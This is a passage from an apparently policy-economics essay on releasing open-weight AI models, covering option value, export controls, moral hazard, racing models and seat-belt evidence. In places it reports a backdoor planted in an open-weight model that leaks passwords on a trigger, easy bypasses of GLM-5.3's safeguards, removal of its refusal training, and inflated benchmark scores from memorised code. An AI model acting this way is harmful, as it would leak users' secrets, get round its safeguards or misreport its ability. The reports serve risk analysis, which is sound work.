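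The developer can also publish a warning and a corrected version. It has no complete list of the people who hold copies, much as toaster makers have no register of owners, so it must rely on users to look for the news. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to watch for new variants of the models they use and for newly reported weaknesses. Corrected weights may arrive late, so companies should also keep their own safeguards that they can update quickly, such as filters on requests and answers. Attackers can read the warning too, so honest users have a reason to act at once.

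Users also need to know whether their copy is genuine. The security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models. When triggered, the altered model disclosed a project's passwords. Testing a model's behaviour can't establish whether a copy is genuine, so Microsoft and Nvidia recommend checking its cryptographic signature, which shows whether the file matches the one its developer published.

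The remaining measure is to protect whatever the model might help someone attack, which doesn't require finding any copies. If a published model is good at finding flaws in a certain program, the program's owners can look for those flaws first, perhaps with the same model. If it helps with biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests. Tse and colleagues think that publication lowers risk overall only if such defences spread faster than attackers gain the new abilities.

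Defenders do get some notice. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading hosted ones, so when a hosted model has a dangerous ability, anyone may soon be able to download a model that has it too. The notice helps only if people act on it, and some NHS trusts did not act on the warnings they had before WannaCry.

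## How much irreversibility should count in the decision to publish weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't reverse the decision, whatever it later learns about the model's dangers. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much extra caution this irreversibility justifies.

### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who waits a year can still develop it, perhaps knowing more about what the wilderness is worth, but loses that choice by developing now. The decision should therefore count the loss of the choice as well as the expected damage. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open option value. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that planners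 who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often. Neither paper rules out irreversible actions, since large enough benefits can outweigh the lost option value.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring 30 units of benefit, but there is a 20% chance that the model has an undiscovered ability that would cause 100 units of harm. Studying the model for a year would reveal whether it has this ability, but the delay would reduce the benefits by 4 units.

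Publish now: 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10

Wait: 0.8 × (30 − 4) = 20.8

The developer that waits publishes only if the study finds no danger, which happens 80% of the time. Otherwise it publishes nothing and gets zero, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 26 = 20.8. Delay alone does not help, because a developer that waited a year, learned nothing and published anyway would get only 26 − 20 = 6. The option value is the difference, 14.8.

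A developer that hosts the model can withdraw it soon after the danger appears. Suppose the net harm in the bad case is then 5, instead of 70 when nobody can withdraw the model. Releasing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 23, which is better than waiting. The same arithmetic supports deploying hosted models iteratively and not publishing weights hastily.

If p is the chance of the dangerous ability, waiting is better than publishing whenever

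p × (100 − 30 + 4) > 4

which means any chance above about 5.4%. A developer that only compared average benefit with average harm would publish at any chance below 30%. The study doesn't need to be very good either. At the original 20% chance, waiting is still better if the study would detect the danger only 30% of the time.

Irreversibility is a reason to delay publishing weights only if developers can learn something while waiting. Some flaws come to light only when outsiders can inspect the weights, so delay doesn't help find those. Hosting the model first lets developers learn a good deal while keeping the option not to publish. Many experts favour this kind of staged release, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

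### When a rival would publish anyway

The harm of 100 counts against publication only if publication causes it. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, the harm will happen whatever the developer does, so the marginal risk is zero. Publishing now is then worth 30, and waiting is worth 26.

| Situation | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights, no equivalent elsewhere | 10 | 20.8 |
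| Hosted model that the developer can withdraw | 23 | 20.8 |
| Published weights, a rival publishes an equivalent anyway | 30 | 26 |

A developer is rarely certain what its rivals will do. In this example, it should keep waiting unless the rival is at least 73% likely to publish. Developers also have an incentive to overestimate that chance, and each can cite the others as a reason to publish. If ten developers hold similar dangerous models and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its own safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

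### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026 some American officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. According to Tech Policy Press, they wanted to retaliate for alleged distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia organised an industry letter against broad restrictions. By Lawfare's count, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations joined it. Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had become news, and that Anthropic did not sign.

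Supporters of open weights make several arguments. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest is that open weights prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Others stress security. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, argues that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, so people can fix them. A fix protects only the copies on which users install it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the greater danger at present is that government restrictions would harm innovation and liberty.

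Download figures support the argument about China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese models had 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026 and American models had 36.5%. The paper proposes giving American developers legal protection to cooperate on security if they publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. If users build their systems around Chinese models and never switch back, waiting also causes an irreversible loss, and the 4 in the example is too low. But American developers had chosen to publish little, so the figures don't show that a legal restriction caused China's lead.

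Opponents reply that a dangerous ability, once published, is permanently available. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which does not sell AI models, describes "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It thinks governments should weigh that risk against benefits such as privacy and lower cost.

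Nearly every company in the dispute has money at stake. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, which keep developers on its hardware, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. Anthropic loses customers to such models. The European bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, and Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* describes its permissive licence as a way to attract users. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many safety concerns are "very genuinely held", but adds that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest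 problem*.

### Reading Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while its security partners tested the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote the three-zone framework with Z.ai, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but the downloadable weights include only the refusal training.

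A month later Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but accept that it also helps defenders.

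The capability results matter more than the safeguard results, since anyone who holds the weights can remove even good safeguards. GLM-5.3 wrote complete working exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April, managed 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In another test, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into one exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. After Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals, it could still do most of its normal tasks.

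Anthropic has an interest in these findings, but other testers mostly agree about the model's ability. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Irregular, a security testing firm, gave the model 13 simulated attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular is not fully independent of Anthropic, because it supplied the test environments from which Claude models broke into real companies.

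Irregular's findings also suggest that some scores are too high. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model's memory of code from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Z.ai's headline score of 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws could be inflated in the same way. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that this score beat those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Memorisation is a less likely explanation when a model finds flaws nobody knew about. Anthropic says GLM-5.3 found such flaws in sessions with its researchers, but the researchers' skill may have helped.

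How much GLM-5.3 added depends on what people could already download. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3, a slightly earlier open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached the most severe outcome on none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. Different testers may have used different settings, so the comparison is rough. Still, GLM-5.3 seems to have been a real advance on earlier open-weight models. Z.ai could not reasonably have argued that an equivalent model was already public, though it could have argued that one soon would be.

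### How much time hosted safeguards buy

A safeguard on a hosted model keeps a dangerous ability from most attackers until someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. Recent estimates of how long that takes are shorter than the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cited early in 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June, with earlier closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber performance, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI trusts the longer figure less because it comes from fewer tests. CAISI assessed the same model separately, and Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla.

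| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5 | About 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading closed American models with open-weight rivals | Just over 4 months |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit test less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic had expected other companies to have comparable models in 6 to 12 months. Judging by this test, the first came in less than three months.

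The lag changes the earlier example. Suppose the harm of 100 would be spread evenly over two years, and a rival is certain to publish an equivalent after five months. Publishing now would add only five months of harm, about 21, so it is worth 30 − 0.2 × 21 ≈ 25.8. Waiting five months loses about 1.7 in benefits and adds no harm, so it is worth 28.3. Waiting any longer would only lose more benefits. For a developer of leading hosted models, a short lag therefore justifies a short delay rather than immediate publication.

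The lag is valuable only if defenders use it. Anthropic's partners used theirs to find flaws, but someone must then repair each program and its users must install the new version. Before WannaCry, 59 days was too short for many NHS trusts to install the repair. A lag of four months gives such organisations about twice as long, minus the time it takes to find the flaws.

### Guns and toads

Governments have tried to recall a published file before. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted designs for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down, because posting them might be an unlicensed arms export. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and file-sharing sites kept copies available.

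Publishing the Liberator's design added little risk at first, because the gun fired a single shot and most Americans could easily buy a better one. But hobbyists kept improving printable designs, and in 2020 a group published the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that needs no regulated gun parts. Rebels fighting Myanmar's military government have since made their own. Judging the risk of publishing gun designs by the Liberator alone would have missed most of what followed. Model weights can also become more dangerous after release, because users can add better tools and training.

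Organisms are even harder to recall because they copy themselves. In 1935 Australian scientists imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released about 2,400 of the young in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. They had not established that the toads would eat the beetles. The toads largely ignored them and spread across northern Australia, poisoning native predators, and nobody has found a way to remove the toads.

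An earlier release in Australia went much better. By the 1920s prickly pear, an imported cactus, had overrun more than 20 million hectares, so delay was harmful. Scientists checked that an Argentine moth would not attack other important plants, then released it in 1926. Within about seven years it had destroyed most of the cactus. This release was also irreversible, but the scientists had studied the main danger first. Their tests were less informative about other places. People later took the moth to the Caribbean, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti.

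### Where export controls can still act

The American government's main legal tool against both the Liberator and Fable 5 was export control. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, if governments apply them at the right points.

A government can intervene at several points before a model's weights are published. It can restrict transfers of privately held weights, as the Biden administration did for the most advanced models in January 2025. That rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. A government can also restrict access to hosted models, which might make distillation harder. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that crude restrictions of this kind can cut off many legitimate users.

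Most export controls are on chips and the machines that make them. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, argues that well-chosen controls delay and weaken China's ability to train frontier models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from producing highly competitive models. An article in Just Security similarly argues that controls may gain time but can't decide who leads. Both sides could be right about the delay, and even a delay of a month or two would lengthen the period in which safeguards on hosted models are useful.

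Chinese companies are trying to do without American chips. Z.ai says it serves GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. Global Times is a state newspaper repeating the company's claim, which is about answering users' requests, not training a frontier model.

After weights are published, a government can mainly act against intermediaries in its jurisdiction, such as hosting companies. Another article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access and do little about misuse at home. American courts may also object. The long legal fight over the gun files was partly about whether they were protected speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model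 Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are. Even a lawful ban on hosting GLM-5.3 would stop an American bank from renting the model but leave attackers abroad with the copies they already had.

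## Moral hazard and risk compensation when fixes are cheap

In the previous section's example, a developer did better by releasing a hosted model immediately, because it could withdraw the model if the model proved dangerous. The example assumed that the developer gives harm to others the same weight as harm to itself. Companies rarely do this, and even one that did might test less once it knew it could correct mistakes quickly. These two reasons for taking less care have different remedies.

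### Telling the two apart

A driver with full insurance on a rental car may squeeze it into a space where they wouldn't risk their own car. This is moral hazard, because someone else would pay for the scratches. A driver who goes faster because they are wearing a seat belt shows risk compensation. They would still be the one hurt in a crash, but they expect a milder injury.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper on technology races, the political scientists Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe distinguish risk compensation from moral hazard by cause. Risk compensation follows when an action becomes less likely to do harm, and moral hazard follows when the harm shifts from the person deciding to someone else.

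When a developer can roll back a model in a day, each defect does less harm, and testing less for that reason is risk compensation. Moral hazard is testing too little because users and third parties suffer most of the harm, and it would exist even if fixes were slow. Making the developer pay for all the harm would remove the moral hazard but not the risk compensation. Some risk compensation is sensible, since it isn't worth spending a month looking for a typing error that takes a minute to correct.

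### A worked example

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A company has a product with N₀ = 100 hidden defects and tests it for t weeks before release. Testing finds defects at a rate of k = 0.5 a week, so each week removes about 39% of those left, and N₀e^(−kt) remain at release. A week of testing costs the company c = $2 million in wages and delayed sales. Each remaining defect does harm H before the company fixes it, and the company bears a share s of that harm, here half. It chooses t to minimise

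ct + sHN₀e^(−kt)

The total is lowest when one more week of testing costs exactly as much as it saves, which means c = k × sHN₀e^(−kt). The number of defects left is then

N = c / (skH)

Suppose fixes are slow, so the harm per defect, H, is $10 million. The company tests for 9.7 weeks and leaves an average of 0.8 defects. If it can fix the product from its own servers, and H falls to $1 million, it tests for 5.1 weeks and leaves an average of 8 defects. Total harm is $8 million in both cases. In general, if N is the average number of defects left, total harm is H × N = c/(sk), which doesn't depend on H. If the company had kept testing for 9.7 weeks, fast fixes would have cut total harm to $0.8 million.

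Now suppose that each defect also does $0.5 million of harm to other people that no fix can undo, such as stolen passwords or illnesses that continue after a shutdown. The company ignores this harm when it decides how long to test.

| | Slow fixes, company bears half | Fast fixes, company bears half | Slow fixes, company bears all | Fast fixes, company bears all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of testing | 9.7 | 5.1 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
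| Defects left | 0.8 | 8 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Fixable harm | $8m | $8m | $4m | $4m |
| Unfixable harm to others | $0.4m | $4m | $0.2m | $2m |

"Bears all" means the company pays for all the fixable harm but not the unfixable harm. Moving from slow to fast fixes multiplies the defects by ten through risk compensation, whether the company bears half or all of the fixable harm. Moving from bearing half to bearing all removes the moral hazard over fixable harm and halves the defects. If the company also had to pay for the unfixable harm, it would leave 2.7 defects under fast fixes instead of 4.

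Fast fixes still save money overall in this example. With the company bearing half, the total cost of testing and harm falls from $27.7 million to $22.1 million. The company's own costs fall by $9.2 million, but everyone else's losses rise from $4.4 million to $8 million. If the unfixable harm were more than about $1.3 million per defect, fast fixes would raise the total cost.

### What would change the result

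The exact cancellation depends on the model's assumption that every week of testing removes the same fraction of the remaining defects. If defects instead get harder to find as testing goes on, so that N₀/(1 + kt) remain after t weeks, the same company leaves $89 million of fixable harm when fixes are slow and $28 million when they are fast. Risk compensation then offsets only part of the benefit of fast fixes.

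There is also a limit to how much testing a company can cut. In the original example, testing isn't worth the money once H falls below $80,000, so the company releases the product with all 100 defects. Any further improvement in fixing then reduces harm in full, because the company has no testing left to cut.

The model keeps k fixed, but a limited release may find defects faster than a laboratory does. If the release doubles k to 1, the company with fast fixes spends 3.2 weeks testing and leaves four defects, half as many as before. That is a fair version of OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, but four defects is still five times as many as the company left when fixes were slow.

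A company can also be wrong about H, the harm each defect does. If it expects $1 million of harm per defect but the actual figure is $10 million because nobody notices the defects for months, the 8 defects cause $80 million of harm. The company would have caused a tenth of that if it had not expected to fix defects quickly.

An approval rule would stop cheap fixes from affecting how much a company tests. If a regulator required 9.7 weeks of testing, the company would leave 0.8 defects no matter how quickly it could repair them. Without such a rule, the outcome depends heavily on s and c.

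Several features of AI probably mean that developers pay for only a small share of the harm their models cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when someone uses a model to make intimate images of a person without consent, that person is harmed, and neither the developer nor the user pays for it.

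Customers can push s up. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on an AI model and bear safety-related costs. These companies will pay more for access to a safer model, so the provider invests in safety to charge more. Competition among them generally leads to more investment. The result depends on no disruptive newcomer upsetting the market, which is a strong assumption in AI. It also applies only to harms whose costs customers bear. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, but has little reason to pay for one that is less useful to someone attacking a hospital.

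Competition between developers raises c, because a company that delays a release by a week can lose customers as well as paying another week's wages. If c doubled to $4 million in the example with fast fixes, the company would leave 16 defects instead of 8, and the fixable harm would double too.

### Sell first, fix later

Economists studied cheap software fixes long before frontier AI. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in patching it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same however many people use the product, so a $2 million patch costs $20 per customer with 100,000 customers and $2 with a million. By contrast, the cost of a car recall grows with the number of cars. At $200 per repair, recalling 100,000 cars costs $20 million and recalling a million costs $200 million.

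A software company has a reason to release early, with more bugs, and make repairs later, when it can spread their cost over more customers. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, market size does not affect the quality that a maker of physical goods chooses. They also found that, for comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling a physical product, but invests more in support after the sale. This fits hosted AI well, since reversing the GPT-4o update would have taken OpenAI about the same work for five million users as for 500 million.

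In the same model, a software monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, probably because it can't charge customers for the full benefit of getting the product sooner. By this reasoning, more bugs at launch are not in themselves evidence of carelessness, since customers may prefer a flawed product now to a better one next year.

The working-paper version, *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), adds competition between two companies. It found that the company whose product is worth more to customers always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs. Customers still benefit more, because they can use the product sooner and the company spends more on patching. Since a monopolist waits too long, some of this hurry may be an improvement.

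The argument that the benefits of early release can offset the harm from bugs is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. A customer who suffers from a bug also got to use the product, and could have bought something else. Someone whose password is stolen by an AI agent got no benefit from the early release and had no choice about it.

### When the seller runs the software

Hosting changes both how quickly the seller can fix defects and who bears the losses from them. When customers run a program on their own computers, they deal with many of the crashes and lost hours themselves. A company that runs the program for them takes on more of those losses. In the worked example, this raises s, which should lead to fewer defects.

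In *Patching the Cloud*, Choudhary and Zhang (2015) compared companies that host their software with companies whose customers run it themselves. They concluded that the hosting company should release earlier, with more defects, and fix a smaller proportion of them, and that it makes a larger profit. They call the release and repair result surprising because the hosting company bears a larger share of the cost of defects.

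The worked example can produce part of this pattern. The company's decision depends on its own cost per defect, s × H, and hosting may change both its share of the harm (s) and the harm per defect (H). If s rises from 0.5 to 1 while H falls from $10 million to $1 million, the company's cost per defect falls from $5 million to $1 million, and the number of defects it leaves rises from 0.8 to 4. A developer can therefore bear a larger share of the harm than a carmaker and still have less reason to test.

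As with the earlier model, more defects can be compatible with a good outcome. Choudhary and Zhang found that the hosting company may leave more defects after patching than the traditional seller, but still fewer than would be socially efficient. It could therefore test less than that seller and still be more careful than society needs. This depends on how much harm a defect does, and an economic model of commercial software is a poor guide to a defect that helps someone make a poison.

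### Races in which better safety leads to more risk

In the software models, companies compete for customers, but researchers on AI governance have worried more about a race in which the first to build a powerful system gains a decisive advantage and an accident hurts everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The winner's level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning, which encourages the others to cut theirs. The pressure to cut safety grows with "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster.

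*Safety Not Guaranteed* extends this to a race that takes time. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period each can wait, use a weaker version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt the two of them. Each state has a reason to wait, because a state that masters the technology can use it without risk.

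In one of the paper's numerical examples, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, and enmity between the two states is fairly low. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, neither state uses it. Between about 17% and 20%, only the state that is behind is too cautious to act. Below 17%, both states use the most powerful version they have at every stage.

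Under these settings, the paper's rules imply that a safety improvement can raise the chance of disaster for two evenly matched rivals. If the powerful version has a 25% risk, both use the weaker one, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 9%. If research cuts that risk to 15%, both switch to the powerful version, and the chance rises to about 16%. The rivals are better off than before the research only once the powerful version's risk falls below roughly 8%.

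This is risk compensation that more than cancels the safety gain. It happens because the states were holding back from using their most powerful technology. Where enmity is high, they already use it, so making it safer reduces the overall risk. In this model, safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between rivals that were showing some restraint.

The model also predicts that a rival that has fallen behind may be more reckless than one that is level, if it badly wants to win and its inferior technology has a decent chance of succeeding. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment consistent with this, in which participants in a simulated race chose unsafe over safe development more often when they were behind. People playing a game have much less at stake than a company or a state, so the experiment is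 better evidence of how people react to falling behind than of the model's predictions about risk.

Trager and several colleagues built a related model for companies, which anyone can try in the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022). In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, imagines a breakthrough that makes many AI systems controllable with little loss of performance. Every company learns the method, yet a few years later their systems are as dangerous as before, because each company used the extra safety to build something more powerful and stay ahead of the others.

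Modeling Cooperation also explains when this would not happen. A company that already builds the most powerful system it can, whatever the danger, has no riskier option to move to, so better safety methods make it safer. The company in the worked example that has stopped testing altogether is in a similar position. The group says a net increase in risk requires restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice", so it expects competition to reduce the benefit of safety research more often than to reverse it. Its model leaves out the possibility that a safety method also makes new and more powerful systems possible.

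### Races that stop

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when rivals would restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. In its model, two companies develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and a disaster would end the profits of both. Each company compares the percentage by which further development would raise its profits with the chance of disaster over the same period. If another month would raise all future profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of disaster, a company continues whatever its rival does. If another month would raise them by 1% and carry a 3% chance of disaster, it prefers to stop only if its rival stops too.

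If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, but if they find out slowly enough, a never-ending race becomes a stable outcome and disaster is eventually certain. Anything that makes disaster less likely at a given level of technology also leads the companies to develop further before stopping, which offsets part of the safety gain.

That would suggest that safety research mostly feeds the race, but a second paper by the same economists gives a different answer for one kind of progress. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can slow down, pause and resume, and safety knowledge advances at its own steady speed, called g, as a fraction of the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the technology stays behind safety knowledge, and the danger grows as the technology gets ahead. In the simplest version, in which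 the risk jumps to a constant level λ as soon as the technology is ahead, two equally advanced companies do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing whenever

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

where α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety moves at half the companies' top speed, pacing is better for both once the yearly risk exceeds 10%. If safety moves at nine-tenths of their top speed, a risk of 2% is enough, because keeping pace now costs them very little growth.

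The best outcome for both companies isn't always what each will choose alone, and the paper's conditions for a stable outcome are stricter than those for the best joint outcome. In both cases, faster safety progress favours pacing, while a lower risk at any given distance ahead favours racing. Even when safety progress is very fast, each company may keep racing because it expects the other to.

In this model, cheap fixes could favour either restraint or racing. If a developer learns from each fix how to make the next AI model safe, its fixes help safety knowledge keep up, which favours restraint. If its fixes only make a given failure less likely to become a disaster, they lower λ and favour racing. The disaster in the model is permanent, so no fix can help once it has happened.

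Pacing is also harder to sustain when companies use internal deployment to hide their most capable systems. If rivals can see a model only after its release, a company can build a larger lead before they respond, which makes breaking away from the pace more tempting.

### How much of a race is moral hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to separate moral hazard from the desire to win. In the model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, over the period from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the stakes of all three, so each takes account of only about a third of the danger that its own speed adds. This corresponds to s = 1/3 in the worked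 example, where the company with fast fixes would leave 12 defects instead of 8.

In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. The share of this gap due to moral hazard depends on which cause the calculation removes first. Removing the contest for the market first closes over 90% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap and moral hazard for 35%. In a milder scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's average share drops to 44%, so moral hazard is the larger cause.

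The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race as fast as the scenario assumes. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes them race that fast. The model therefore shows only what would have to be true if companies raced this fast, not that real companies are racing.

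The model suggests that making companies spend more on safety would help only to a limited extent. In it, requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, up from 5%, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't restrict speed, so in the model each company still has as much to gain from going faster as before. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

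In the model, companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability research immediately. None could get ahead, and each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear all of the danger it added. Real publication falls well short of this because companies release findings late and withhold some, and foreign rivals can read them. Openness here means sharing research findings, not publishing a finished model's weights.

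## Evidence on whether cheap fixes make firms and users less careful

The models in the previous section predict that a company will test less when it can fix defects cheaply. Most of the numbers in them are assumed, so they can't show how large the effect is in practice. No published study appears to have measured it in AI developers. The closest evidence is about drivers, software companies and people who rely on automated systems.

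### Seat belts and careless driving

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules and compared that with the actual number. In 1975 he reported that the rules had saved almost nobody overall. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians did, and non-fatal accidents increased. He concluded that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully.

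Other researchers disputed the size of this "Peltzman effect". Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several earlier studies had found substantially fewer deaths among car occupants in crashes. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some careless driving but a far larger benefit from the equipment. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), and said his critics accept the basic theory but argue about how strongly people respond in particular cases.

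Mandatory seat belt laws provided a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. A driver's seat belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav compared states between 1983 and 1997. They found that belt use reduced deaths among car occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside the car. They could also reproduce some earlier evidence of careless driving, which they attributed to reverse causation. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts cause no deaths.

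*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the comparison to 2019. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, deaths among occupants fell by 5–9%. Most of the estimates show no effect on people outside the car. The exceptions are mainly estimates that give populous states more weight, so the laws may have made some drivers less careful.

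Cohen and Einav's data include about 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 other deaths a year. A 5–9% cut in occupant deaths would save roughly 1,750 to 3,150 people a year. Deaths outside the car would have to rise by 35–63% to cancel that out, and neither study found an increase close to that size.

Careless driving could also kill more occupants, which would make the 5–9% fall smaller than it would otherwise be. A rough calculation shows by how much. If belts prevent a share e of the crash deaths that would otherwise occur, and a share u of people wear them, deaths are proportional to 1 − eu. Cohen and Einav cite laboratory evidence that e is 40–50%. They estimate that this type of law raises belt use by 22 percentage points, and average use without a law was about 30%. Raising u from 30% to 52% should therefore cut deaths by 10–13%. The measured fall is between a tenth and three-fifths smaller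 than that.

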